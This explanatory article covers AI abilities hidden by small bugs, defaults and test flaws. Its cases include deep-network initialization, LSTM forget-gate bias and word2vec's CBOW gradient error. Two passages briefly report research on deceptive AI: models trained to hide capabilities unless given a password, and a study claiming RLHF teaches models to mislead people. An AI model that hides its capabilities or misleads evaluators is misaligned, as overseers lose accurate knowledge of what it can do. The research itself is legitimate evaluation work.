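# AI capabilities hidden by small bugs: R2D2 and other cases, and what they mean for forecasting and testing

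## How a small flaw can hide a large ability

A hidden capability is an ability that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a method for training one, would show if someone removed one small flaw and changed nothing else. The flaw may be a coding error, a poor default setting that people copy from one project to the next, or a test that marks right answers wrong. Possible cases appear in image recognition, game playing and language models, from the 1990s to 2026. The main one is R2D2, a game-playing agent from 2019 whose designers reconsidered the habit of setting an agent's memory to zero during training. Understanding how a flaw this small can matter so much, and go unnoticed for so long, requires some background on how these systems learn.

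### How training works

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights, often millions or billions of them. Given an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, the network computes an output, such as a probability for each label that the photograph might deserve. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats a short cycle. The program runs a small batch of examples through the network, compares the outputs with the right answers and boils the error down to one number, the loss. For labelling tasks the loss on an example is usually −log(p), where p is the probability that the network gave to the right label. It is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Next the program computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Then it moves every weight a little way in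 the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that a person chooses, and many programs shrink it as training goes on. Engineers train a language model in the same way, using the next word (or piece of a word) in a text as the right answer.

Reinforcement learning does without right answers. An agent acts in an environment, say a video game, and receives rewards, say points. In one common family of methods the network estimates, for each situation and each possible action, how much reward will follow in the long run, and training pulls each estimate towards

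reward just received + discount × best estimate for the next situation

where the discount is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The network's own estimates appear in the target, so an error in them feeds into later training. The agent also gathers its own examples by playing. If it plays badly and never reaches the second level, it gets no practice at the second level. A small fault early on can therefore end up looking like an agent that is simply poor at the game.

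### Why a wrong line often causes no crash

Ordinary software often stops with an error message when it has a bug, but neural network training "fails silently", as the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy wrote in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019). Every line of code can be valid even when the program as a whole doesn't do what the programmer intended.

Programmers often flip training images left to right to get more variety out of the same data. If the task is to tell which way an arrow points, the program must also swap the label of each flipped image. Karpathy notes that a network can still do well when the programmer forgets the swap and many of the labels are wrong. The network learns to detect which images are mirrored, for example from backwards lettering, and reverses its answer for those. He describes something similar with programs that accidentally mix up data from separate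 examples in a batch, where the network typically learns to ignore data from the other examples.

In another of his examples, someone caps the loss instead of the gradient. Programmers often cap the size of the gradient so that one odd example cannot throw the weights far off course. But if the loss is capped, any example with a loss above the cap counts as a constant. A constant has a gradient of zero, so the network stops learning from the examples it gets most wrong. Because that signal is gone, the network cannot compensate as it could with the mirrored photographs, which still contained the information needed to undo the mistake. Flaws that remove information or signal are therefore probably a better place to look for large hidden capabilities than flaws that scramble it in a way the network can unscramble.

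Either way, the programmer sees the loss fall and the model work to some degree. Nobody knows beforehand what score the correct program would reach, so 80% accuracy might be the best a method can do, or a bug might be lowering the score of a method capable of 95%. The programmer can still check a few results that are known in advance. An untrained network choosing among n labels should start with a loss of about −log(1/n), which is 2.3 for ten labels. It should be able to memorise a handful of examples perfectly, and it should do worse when every input is blank. Karpathy recommends all of these checks, and they catch many bugs, but a program with the forgotten label swap could pass them all.

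He describes the usual damage as modest: "Most of the time it will train but silently work a bit worse." Silent flaws rarely hide large capabilities, and a list of famous cases will make such flaws look more common than they are.

Reinforcement learning is even harder to debug. Matthew Rahtz spent eight months of spare time reproducing a system from OpenAI and DeepMind that learns from human feedback, and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). For a couple of months his training runs failed because of how his code rescaled rewards and pixel values at one stage. The obvious thing to check was the accuracy of the part that predicted rewards, and it looked fine throughout. But the agent did much better when it received the difference between successive video frames instead of the frames themselves, and he could not see why such a simple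 task should need that. Subtracting one frame from the next removes the static background, which suggested that the problem was in how the pixels were scaled.

Rahtz also found that fixing a bug can make results worse. His code used dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. He noticed that two copies of a network were dropping different parts when they should have processed their video clips identically. When he corrected this, training broke completely, although the network's measured accuracy looked the same as before. Perhaps his other settings had come to suit the faulty version. A correction's failure to improve results is only weak evidence that the original code was right.

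### Where the flaw can sit

Some flaws are in the training rule, which is everything that determines how the weights change, including the loss, the gradient, the learning rate and the training examples. A network trained with such a flaw actually lacks the ability, which is latent in the method. Fixing the code doesn't change the existing weights, so someone has to train again to see the difference.

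Other flaws are in the code that runs a trained model. The weights may be good, but the code may scale the input wrongly, leave dropout on after training, or never load the saved weights. Fixing the code improves the model's performance immediately because the weights already contained the ability.

A flaw in the test can also hide an ability. An evaluation harness, the code that puts questions to a model, runs it and grades its answers, may cut an answer short or reject a correct one because of its format. The ability is again latent in the weights, and the model may even have been showing it all along in answers that were marked wrong.

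The flaw and the ability are not always in the same place. *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) describes a training script that was meant to save a copy of the model each time its loss on held-back examples improved, and to restore the last good copy once that loss began to rise. But the script stored only a reference to the live weights, which kept changing, so restoring the "copy" replaced the weights with themselves. The better model had existed for one round of training and was never saved, so only another run could bring it back.

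*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) gives stricter definitions for abilities latent in the weights. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It *possesses* the capability if it would exhibit it under some reasonable prompt, which excludes prompts that effectively supply the ability. The capability is *hidden* from a developer or auditor who does not know which prompt works. The researchers built models with hidden capabilities by training them to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. An auditor without the password would by default see a weak model. The definition excludes abilities that a little further training would reveal, and it does not address training methods, so it covers only some of the cases relevant here.

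### The term "capability overhang"

Writers on AI often discuss hidden abilities under the name "capability overhang", a phrase whose meaning has shifted a good deal. The word "overhang" comes from arguments about unused computing hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) applies it to a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time anyone develops the software. *Computing Overhang*, an entry on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a related situation, in which new algorithms use existing computing power far more efficiently than the old ones did. The sister site Alignment Forum lists a 2012 book chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon as the reference for that idea.

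Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied the word "overhang" to the models themselves. He had co-written *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), which pointed out that a large model's overall loss is predictable but its specific abilities are not. On 28 November of that year, in issue 310 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Clark (2022) discussed a list of 137 abilities that researchers had found in large language models but not in smaller ones. He called this a "capabilities overhang" and wrote that "today's models are far more capable than we think". People knew of those 137 abilities only because someone had built a test for each, and he asked about the abilities nobody had thought to test for. The following March he applied the term to GPT-4, saying that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent of what the model could do when it was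 released (quoted in Willison, 2023).

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is an example of what he had in mind. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that 19 months passed between the GPT-3 paper and the paper showing that such models often do better when asked to reason step by step. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022) reports that a single general-purpose prompt of this kind raised an off-the-shelf model with 175 billion weights from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder one, without changing the weights. The effect was much like that of a one-line bug fix, although the model had no bug and people just hadn't yet found a good way to prompt it.

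By 2026, businesses were using the phrase even more broadly. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) uses it for the gap between what AI tools can do and what ordinary users do with them. The company's main evidence is that a heavy user (at the 95th percentile) uses seven times as much of the models' reasoning as the median user on the same paid plan. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) refers instead to the value that people, businesses and countries capture, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had kept hearing the phrase used in that sense at Davos. This is a gap in adoption, and it could be enormous even if the most skilled users had already found everything the models can do.

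A hidden capability in the narrow sense requires an identifiable flaw. The term also includes abilities latent in a training method, which Clark's phrase leaves out because he was writing about existing models. An overhang of untried prompts or unused tools tends to shrink gradually as millions of people experiment, whereas one person can fix a flaw in an afternoon. Some writers conclude from this that progress may come without warning.

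### What counts as a case

Not every improvement removes a flaw, although in hindsight the older method was always missing something. Some short corrections fix a coding slip, which makes a program do something its author didn't intend. The missing division in word2vec, a much-copied program that turns words into lists of numbers, was a slip of this kind. Other corrections replace an inherited default, which does what its first author intended but in a setting nobody chose it for. Karpathy warns about one such default. Code written for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, commonly cuts the learning rate tenfold after 30 passes through the data, or almost 40 million examples. With a collection of 10,000 images, 30 passes cover only 300,000 examples, so a programmer who borrows the code may stop the learning far too early. The zeroed memory that R2D2's designers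 questioned is another inherited default.

The remaining possibility is a new idea that takes little code. A residual connection, which adds a layer's input back to its output, takes about a line of code and made much deeper networks trainable. Earlier programmers had simply not thought of it, which is different from mistyping something or carrying over a setting from elsewhere. One way to tell the three cases apart is to imagine showing the old line to the person who wrote it. Someone who had made a slip would be embarrassed, someone who had used a default would say they had never really chosen it, and someone without the new idea would ask for an explanation. It can still be hard to separate a default from a new idea, because discovering that a default is bad can take real research.

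The first of four questions to ask about each case is whether the researchers changed only one thing. New systems usually include many changes, and people tend to credit the short, memorable one. The best evidence is an ablation, an experiment that restores the old line of code and leaves everything else the same.

A gain that follows a change may be no larger than luck would produce. Rahtz reran a configuration he had thought was sound, and it succeeded in one run out of three. At that success rate, a change that does nothing would still have a failed run before it and a successful run after it about 22% of the time. With three runs before the change and three after, three failures followed by three successes would occur about 1% of the time.

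A flaw that survives for years in code that many people read and use suggests that ordinary checking does not catch such flaws, whereas one that its author finds within a week is little evidence about the field. Flaws can survive partly because testing for them takes so much computing time. By Rahtz's figures, training an agent to play the simple video game Pong took about 10 hours on 16 processors, so three repeats used 480 processor-hours. Few people will use that much computing time to test a line of code that looks fine.

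The last question is what false belief, if any, the flaw supported. Sometimes there is none, because everyone knew the program was unfinished. The serious cases are those in which people mistook the result of a faulty set-up for a fact about the method. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a 2026 critique, examines a possible instance. The paper it discusses had reported that training language models on human approval makes them better at misleading people. In one of its experiments, the model answered questions about stories, but the critics found that the training code had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The automatic judge that assigned the rewards had no access to the story. Under those conditions a model can hardly learn to answer correctly, but it can still learn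 to sound convincing, so the experiment is poor evidence about how the same training would affect a model given the whole story.

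## Deep and recurrent networks that would not train, 1990s to 2015

From the early 1990s until about 2010, many researchers believed that gradient descent, the cycle of small weight adjustments described above, could not train a network of many layers without special help. Glorot and Bengio observed in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks* (2010) that nobody seemed to have managed it before 2006. The mathematics behind the belief was sound, but its results were so discouraging partly because of two choices that programmers copied from one another: the size of the random starting weights and the function used between layers.

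### The shrinking gradient

Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results along with a constant called a bias, and passes the total through a curved function called a nonlinearity. Without the curve a stack of layers would be no more powerful than a single one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The traditional choice was the sigmoid,

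σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1.

To find the gradient for a weight in an early layer, the program works backwards from the loss, multiplying at every layer by that layer's weights and by the slope of the nonlinearity. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(x) × (1 − σ(x)), which is at most 1/4, when σ(x) is 0.5. Leaving the weights aside, ten layers pass back at most (1/4)^10 of the signal, or about one part in a million. Bigger weights could make up for this, but they also push the sigmoid towards its flat ends, where the slope is close to zero.

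Sepp Hochreiter analysed this "vanishing gradient" in a 1991 thesis. The problem is worse in a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory, its recurrent state, from each step to the next. Training treats the network as if it had one layer for every time step, all with the same weights, so a sequence of 100 steps behaves like 100 layers.

The failure is also easy to misread. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) explain in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* that only the part of a recurrent network's gradient that concerns the distant past becomes small. The network keeps learning from recent inputs and its loss keeps falling, so the programmer sees a working system that happens to be bad at remembering things.

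### Starting weights and nonlinearities

In 2006, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues got deep networks to train by using pre-training, which meant training a network one layer at a time before training the whole network in the ordinary way. For a few years, pre-training seemed necessary. Glorot and Bengio pointed out that it is, among other things, an elaborate way of choosing starting weights, and they asked what was wrong with the simple way of choosing them.

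The common rule was to draw each weight at random from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of units in the previous layer. This gives the weights a variance of 1/(3n). When a gradient passes back through a layer of n units, its variance is multiplied by n × 1/(3n), or 1/3. Five layers therefore cut the variance by a factor of 243, and the typical size of the gradient by a factor of about 16, even before counting the effect of the nonlinearity. To keep the gradient steady, the weights need a variance of 1/n. Glorot and Bengio proposed a range of ±√6/√(n + m), where m is the number of units in the next layer, as a compromise between keeping gradients steady on the way back and signals steady on the way forward. When the layers are equally wide, this multiplies the old starting weights by √3, or about 1.7.

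They tested the rule on networks with up to five hidden layers of 1,000 units each, and chose the best learning rate separately for each version, so that the old rule had a fair chance. One task, Shapeset, used computer-generated pictures of one or two overlapping shapes, in unlimited supply. The others used handwritten digits (MNIST) and two sets of small photographs. Besides the sigmoid they tried tanh, a similar curve that runs from −1 to 1 and has a slope of 1 in the middle, and softsign, which resembles tanh but flattens out more gradually. Glorot and Bengio report these percentages of wrong answers on test images:

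| Nonlinearity and starting weights | Shapeset | MNIST | CIFAR-10 photographs | Small ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, old rule | 82.61 | 2.21 | 57.28 | 70.66 |
| Tanh, old rule | 27.15 | 1.76 | 55.9 | 70.58 |
| Tanh, new rule | 15.60 | 1.64 | 52.92 | 68.57 |
| Softsign, old rule | 16.27 | 1.64 | 55.78 | 69.14 |

On Shapeset, the factor of 1.7 cut the tanh network's errors by over 40%. The sigmoid network did barely better than guessing among the nine possible answers. Its last hidden layer quickly got stuck with outputs near 0, where the sigmoid curve is almost flat. Networks with four hidden layers slowly left this state, but the one with five never did.

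On the photographs, the new rule gained only two or three percentage points. On Shapeset, switching from tanh to softsign helped almost as much as rescaling the weights, so the old scaling was not the only problem. Under the old rule, the gradients on the weights of tanh networks were about the same size in every layer at the start of training, which complicates the textbook account of vanishing gradients. The signal passed back between layers did shrink towards the bottom of the network, but the forward signal shrank towards the top, and the two effects cancelled. Glorot and Bengio suspected that differences between layers that developed later in training did part of the harm, and they wrote that many of their observations remained unexplained.

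The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which eventually displaced the sigmoid in most deep networks, is simpler than any of these. It outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 1 when x is positive, so active units pass the gradient back undiminished. In 2011 Glorot and colleagues reported in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* that deep networks of ReLUs could reach their best performance without pre-training, given plenty of labelled examples. Pre-training still helped when most of the data had no labels. Speech recognition researchers similarly credited pre-training at first for the success of deep networks, then found that random starting weights did equally well given enough labelled recordings.

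### Momentum and the scale of the starting weights

James Martens had already trained deep networks from random weights in 2010 with a rival method, Hessian-free optimization. It is much more complicated than plain gradient descent and accounts for how the gradient changes as the weights change. Its success suggested that plain gradient descent was too crude to train such networks. In *On the importance of initialization and momentum in deep learning* (2013), Sutskever, Martens and colleagues showed that gradient descent was mostly adequate.

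They used momentum, a technique from 1964 in which each update carries over part of the previous one:

velocity = μ × previous velocity − learning rate × gradient

new weight = old weight + velocity

Setting μ to 0 gives ordinary gradient descent, while a μ close to 1 lets repeated small pushes in the same direction build up speed. Their best results came from a variant by Yurii Nesterov, which measures the gradient at the point the velocity is about to carry the weights to.

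The test problems were autoencoders of 7 to 11 layers, networks that must reproduce an image after compressing it through a narrow middle layer. On images of faces, the training error was 36.4 without momentum, 7.7 with the best momentum setting, and 7.5 with an improved version of the Hessian-free method. On images of simple curves, the corresponding errors were 0.48, 0.074 and 0.058.

They then varied the scale of the starting weights on the curves problem. Doubling it raised the error only from 0.074 to 0.083, but halving it raised the error to 16, more than 200 times the original. Someone who started with weights half the size, and changed nothing else, could reasonably have reported that the network could not learn.

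Sutskever and colleagues also trained plain recurrent networks of 100 units on problems that Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber had designed in the 1990s to require long memory. In one, the network reads a sequence of about 80 steps and must add two marked numbers from it. A network that ignores its memory gets 82% of the sums wrong. With well-chosen starting weights, the failure rate was 39% without momentum and 0.025% with the strongest Nesterov momentum. Both rates are averages over only four runs, and failures did not fall steadily as momentum increased. An intermediate setting gave 21%, while a weaker one gave 2%. The best scale for the starting input weights was 0.001 on some problems and 0.1 on others, and one problem was solvable only after the experimenters shifted the data to have an average of zero. Success therefore required several adjustments together, and changing a single line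 of code would not have been enough.

Even so, Sutskever's thesis, *Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, describes the result as contradicting "widespread beliefs" about what simple methods could do, and attributes earlier failures partly to flawed starting weights. Some experts had also advised against momentum, because analyses in the 1990s had found that it gives no lasting advantage in the final stage of training, when noise from the random batches dominates. But deep networks make most of their useful progress before that stage, so the theory was misapplied.

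### The forget gate of the LSTM

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had their own answer to the vanishing gradient, the long short-term memory network or LSTM (1997). It became the standard recurrent network for many years, and game-playing agents such as R2D2 later used it for their memory. In its usual form, each memory cell follows the rule

new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

where f, the forget gate, and i, the input gate, are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step by passing a weighted sum through a sigmoid.

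The 1997 version had no forget gate. It kept all of the old memory at every step, as if f were always 1, which let gradients travel back along the memory without shrinking. But it could not clear its memory during an endless stream of input. *Learning to Forget* (Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, 2000) found that the standard LSTM failed on continual versions of the usual test problems, but solved them easily with a forget gate added.

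Programmers commonly initialized the new gate with small random weights and a bias of 0, so it began at about σ(0) = 0.5. An untrained network then halves its memory at every step and retains about one millionth of it (0.5^20) after 20 steps. With a bias of 1, the gate starts at 0.73 and the network retains about 0.2% after 20 steps, roughly 2,000 times as much. With a bias of 2, it retains about 8%. The gradient flowing back along the memory shrinks by the same factors, so a bias of 0 in effect restored the vanishing gradient problem that the LSTM was designed to solve.

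Training can raise the gate above 0.5, and *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* (2021) notes that trained LSTMs can hold it near 1 and lose nothing. But to learn this, the network needs a training signal from the distant past showing that remembering helps, and almost none of that signal arrives.

Gers and colleagues had already recommended a positive starting bias in the paper that introduced the gate. Fifteen years later, Jozefowicz and colleagues found that recent LSTM papers did not mention the advice and that many practitioners had never heard of it. They warned that without this bias "we may erroneously conclude that the LSTM is incapable" of learning long-range patterns.

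Jozefowicz and colleagues came across the problem while searching for a design that would beat both the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit, or GRU. The GRU, introduced in 2014, uses one gate to set the balance between old memory and new content, and another group had found that it beat the LSTM on a range of tasks. Jozefowicz and colleagues tested 230,000 configurations of more than 10,000 alternative designs. A few did better on some problems, but none did so consistently. Setting the forget gate's bias to 1 improved the ordinary LSTM on nearly every task, and they called this "the simple improvement over the LSTM that we set out to discover".

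The paper's abstract states that the bias "closes the gap" with the GRU, which slightly overstates the results. On an arithmetic task with distracting symbols, the bias raised the LSTM's accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%, past the GRU's 89.6%. On predicting the next character of made-up XML code, it raised accuracy from 42.5% to 44.4%, closing a little over half of the gap with the GRU's 46.0%. In larger models of English text, the LSTM was already ahead, and the bias slightly extended its lead. The GRU's own gate also starts at about 0.5 by default, and the paper reports no GRU with a similar adjustment, so it compared the corrected LSTM with a GRU that still had much the same problem.

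These gains of one or two points are smaller than the figure of one part in a million would suggest. The training code for these tasks passed gradients back through only 35 steps at a time, and many of the patterns were shorter than that. A bad starting bias matters most when the lag is long. *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Warp Time?* (Tallec and Ollivier, 2018) showed that for long lags even a bias of 1 is too low. A forget gate that stays at f retains information for roughly 1/(1 − f) steps, which is 2 steps at 0.5 and less than 4 at 0.73. To remember for T steps, the gate should start near 1 − 1/T, which requires a bias of log(T − 1), or about 4.6 for 100 steps. The paper's "chrono initialization" gives each memory cell a different timescale, up to the longest lag the programmer expects, and sets the input gate's bias to the negative of the forget gate's. It helped greatly on artificial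 tests of long memory, and little or not at all where short-range patterns dominated.

In *Gate Initialisation versus Recurrent Dropout and Zoneout in Learning Long Dependencies*, Kholodniak and Prokhorov (2026) ran a controlled comparison, training small LSTMs and GRUs 720 times on two tasks: adding two marked numbers, and recalling at the end of a sequence which of eight symbols had appeared at the start. Half of the runs used chrono initialization, and the other half used conventional values, which for the LSTM already included the forget bias of 1. The runs also varied in sequence length, random seed and the kind of random noise added to the recurrent connections to prevent overfitting.

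Within 5,000 updates, all 360 chrono runs learned their task, against 120 of the 360 conventional runs. The type of noise made less difference than the starting values did. When the experimenters repeated part of the comparison in PyTorch, a widely used software library, all 60 chrono runs succeeded, against 27 of the 60 conventional runs, so a quirk in their own code is unlikely to explain the difference. The programmer did not need to know the right timescale, since 119 of 120 runs still succeeded with a setting about four times too long or too short.

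Many of the failed runs were only slow to train. Kholodniak and Prokhorov took 160 conventional runs from conditions with at least one failure and gave them four times as many updates, which raised the number of successes from 25 to 121. For the LSTM adding numbers over 200 steps, successes rose from 0 out of 35 to 35 out of 35. An experimenter who stopped at the original number of updates would have recorded that the LSTM could not learn this task.

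The size of the contrast depends partly on the set-up, because Kholodniak and Prokhorov deliberately chose lengths at which conventional starting values would work poorly, and both tasks are artificial. Chrono initialization also changes several things at once (the average bias, the spread of timescales and, in the LSTM, the input gate), and the experiment cannot show which of them matters.

### Bug, default or new idea

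The sigmoid, the ±1/√n rule and the zero bias were inherited defaults, not coding errors, and hardly anyone had chosen them specifically for deep networks or long sequences. The zero bias comes closest to an ordinary mistake, because the correct instruction had been in print since 2000 and people left it out. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) called a large starting bias "a well-known trick of the trade", but PyTorch's default still started the gate near 0.5 when *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* measured it in 2021.

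In all these cases the ability was latent in the method, but finding the other two flaws took research. Someone had to work out how variance changes from layer to layer, and that work continues for gated networks. *A Random-Matrix Criterion for Initializing Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) derives how large an LSTM's or GRU's random initial weights should be for a given spread of biases.

It is harder to say how much ability the flaws were hiding in 1995, but for image recognition, fixing them and changing nothing else would probably have brought only a modest improvement. The new starting weights helped most on Shapeset, where a program kept generating new images and training ran to millions of updates. On MNIST, with 50,000 training images, they lowered the tanh network's error by about a tenth of a percentage point. The ReLU result depended on large labelled collections. *ImageNet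 Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a republished account of AlexNet, reports that this 2012 network, which convinced many researchers of the value of deep learning, had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. A programmer in 1995 who knew the right starting weights and nonlinearity would still have lacked the photographs and a computer able to process them.

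The recurrent networks are a stronger example. Their test sequences came from a random-number generator, so no data had to be collected, and the networks had only about 100 units. A single run of this size was probably feasible on a 1990s computer, although searching through many settings would have been very slow. The belief that simple training could not learn long-range patterns seems to have resulted largely from poor settings.

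Residual connections, which spread through image recognition from 2015, were a design change rather than a bug fix. An ordinary layer turns its input x into some function F(x). A residual layer outputs x + F(x), so its slope is 1 plus the slope of F, and the gradient can travel back through the whole stack along a path that doesn't shrink it. Residual connections support the argument that breakthroughs are one-line changes, but the older line, which outputs F(x) alone, contained no error or badly chosen number. Adding x changes what the layer has to learn from a complete replacement for its input to a correction to it.

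LSTMs already used the same principle. Jozefowicz and colleagues explain that an LSTM computes a change and adds it to the memory, so after 1,000 steps the memory is a sum of 1,000 changes, and each change receives its share of the gradient directly. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used addition to carry signals across time steps in 1997. Researchers took another 18 years to carry signals across layers in the same way, although by then every LSTM user had the addition in their code.

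## Errors in widely copied training code, 2013 to 2020

The initial weights and biases that held back deep and recurrent networks were poor choices, but the code did what its programmers intended. Word2vec seems to have contained a mathematical error, which other programmers reproduced in their own libraries.

### Word2vec's missing division

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues released word2vec in 2013. The program reads a large body of text and gives each word a vector, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. Other programs can then use the vectors instead of the words, for example to pick out names in news articles.

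Word2vec offers two training schemes. Continuous bag-of-words (CBOW) averages the vectors of a word's neighbours and uses the average to predict the word. Skip-gram uses the word to predict each neighbour separately, which takes longer. Mikolov observed in 2013 that CBOW vectors tended to be worse, and later researchers found the same. İrsoy, Benton and Stratos (2020) found this surprising because the two schemes update the vectors in very similar ways. In *Corrected CBOW Performs as well as Skip-gram*, they argued that the main cause was probably an error in the code.

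Suppose the hidden word has C neighbours with vectors v₁ to v_C. Their average is

a = (v₁ + v₂ + … + v_C) / C

Word2vec keeps a second set of vectors for words in their role as prediction targets. Let u be the target vector of the hidden word, and n₁ to n_k the target vectors of k randomly drawn words, known as negative samples. The loss is

loss = −log σ(u·a) − log σ(−n₁·a) − … − log σ(−n_k·a)

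where σ is the sigmoid and u·a is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. Training therefore pulls the average towards the hidden word and pushes it away from the random ones. The gradient with respect to the average is

G = (σ(u·a) − 1)u + σ(n₁·a)n₁ + … + σ(n_k·a)n_k

Word2vec has to adjust the vector of each neighbour, which makes up only 1/C of the average of all C neighbours. If G is the gradient for the average, the correct gradient for each neighbour is therefore G/C, but word2vec used G. With ten neighbours, it moved each of their vectors ten times as far as it should have.

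Copies of the early code suggest how this happened. One version summed the neighbours' vectors, and G is the correct gradient for a sum. A later version averaged the vectors but did not change the update. Some early comparisons of the two schemes may therefore have used a correct update.

Lowering the learning rate could not correct the error, because it would also have shrunk the updates to the target vectors, whose gradients were already correct. Word2vec also picks a random window width for each word, so the size of the error kept changing.

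İrsoy and colleagues worked out how far the faulty update pointed away from the correct one. They assumed for simplicity that all the correct gradients, for C neighbours and k + 1 targets, have the same length. The faulty update multiplies the neighbours' share by C and leaves the targets' share unchanged, which makes the cosine of the angle between the two updates

(C² + k + 1) / √((C³ + k + 1)(C + k + 1))

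The cosine between the faulty and correct update directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. With ten neighbours and five negative samples, it is 106/√(1006 × 16), or about 0.84, an angle of 33 degrees. A small enough step in the faulty direction still lowers the loss, so users saw training work. The cosine never drops below 0.68 for settings of up to 20 neighbours and 20 negative samples, and İrsoy and colleagues suggest that this may be why the error went unnoticed.

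### How much the correction gained

To measure the effect, they wrote their own program, *kōan*, and trained CBOW on the English Wikipedia with and without the division. They also trained vectors with Gensim, a widely used library with its own version of word2vec. The first column of results below averages the scores from three tests that compare the vectors with human ratings of word similarity and two that use analogies. The second column gives the score of a program that used the vectors to recognise names in news text.

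| Program and scheme | Similarity and analogies | Name recognition |
|---|---|---|
| kōan, CBOW without the division | 64.7 | not reported |
| kōan, CBOW with the division | 68.9 | 87.8 |
| kōan, skip-gram | 66.0 | 88.2 |
| Gensim, CBOW | 64.0 | 84.4 |
| Gensim, skip-gram | 66.6 | 88.4 |

The correction improved all five of CBOW's test scores, raising their average by 4.2 points and leaving each above skip-gram's. In name recognition, it nearly closed a four-point gap. CBOW also remained faster, as skip-gram took 3.3 times as long to make five passes through Wikipedia. People who chose skip-gram for its quality had accepted the longer computing time partly because of a missing division in the CBOW code.

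The choice of learning rates weakens the comparison. İrsoy and colleagues tried four values for CBOW, from 0.025 to 0.1, and chose 0.025 for Gensim and 0.075 for the corrected version. Tuning each version separately is reasonable, because the correct update is smaller and needs a higher rate. But 0.025 was the lowest value they tried, so the faulty code might have done better with a lower one. They left skip-gram at its default rate, so the better results from tuned CBOW are weak evidence that CBOW is the better method.

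The gain also did not appear on every task. Gensim's faulty CBOW vectors beat the corrected ones on two of three language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark, judging the sentiment of film reviews (86.7% against 85.3%) and matching questions to answers (70.7% against 68.6%). On the third, which has two test sets, the corrected vectors tied on one and were 1.7 points ahead on the other.

More data seems to shrink the difference. When İrsoy and colleagues trained larger vectors on a much bigger collection of web pages, the corrected version scored only 1.5 points higher than the faulty one (73.3 against 71.8). Facebook's fastText library has the same error by default, but another group tuned it, trained it on web-scale text and found that its CBOW vectors beat skip-gram's in several languages. The error hid a modest amount of capability, and a user with enough text and time for tuning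 could get most of it without changing the code.

### How the error spread

In February 2018, a user raised the problem on Gensim's public issue tracker. *Is this a bug in the CBOW code or my misunderstanding?* (l11x0m7, 2018) pointed to a condition that made the program divide the update only if it was *not* averaging. The chain rule requires the division when averaging but not when summing, so Gensim had the two cases reversed, and deleting the word "not" would have corrected both.

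A maintainer answered "No bug" and closed the issue the same day. He reasoned that raising an average by some amount requires raising every number in it by that amount. This is true, but gradient descent moves each vector in proportion to that vector's own effect on the loss, rather than moving the average by a given amount. He made a better argument in the same thread when he said that the undivided update keeps the steps about equally large whatever the width of the window. When another user cited Rong's *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained* (2014), a derivation that includes the factor 1/C, the maintainer replied that he trusted the original authors' source code more.

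After İrsoy and colleagues published their results, Gensim's maintainer objected that their tuning was too coarse and that their program differed from Gensim in other ways, including how it treated window widths. The data scientist Warmerdam (2021), in *Ten Year Old Bug?*, agreed that the paper should have shown more clearly that only one thing had changed. This objection matters somewhat for name recognition, where the faulty and corrected vectors came from different programs. It matters much less for the rise from 64.7 to 68.9, because both scores came from kōan, and kōan with the error put back scored about the same as Gensim. The maintainer was not persuaded, and a copy of Gensim's source file *word2vec inner* stored in May 2026 still divides only when summing.

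Gensim's programmers had deliberately matched the original code, and the maintainer cited the match as evidence that Gensim was right. FastText has a switch for the division but leaves it off for CBOW, and Sent2vec, a program for whole sentences, inherited the problem because it builds on fastText. A researcher who compared CBOW with skip-gram in several of these programs would have seen the same weakness each time and could easily have mistaken the agreement for independent confirmation. In reinforcement learning, programmers have also had the opposite problem, introducing new errors as they rewrote published methods.

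A finite-difference check would have exposed the slip in minutes. The programmer picks a weight w, moves it up and down by a tiny amount ε, and measures the slope of the loss directly:

slope ≈ (loss at w + ε − loss at w − ε) / 2ε

The measured slope should match the gradient the code computes. For a neighbour's vector in a window of ten, word2vec's gradient would have been ten times the measured slope. İrsoy and colleagues point out that such checks were already standard advice in 2012, when Léon Bottou warned of finding errors in "code that has been quietly used for years". Kōan's tests include a gradient check.

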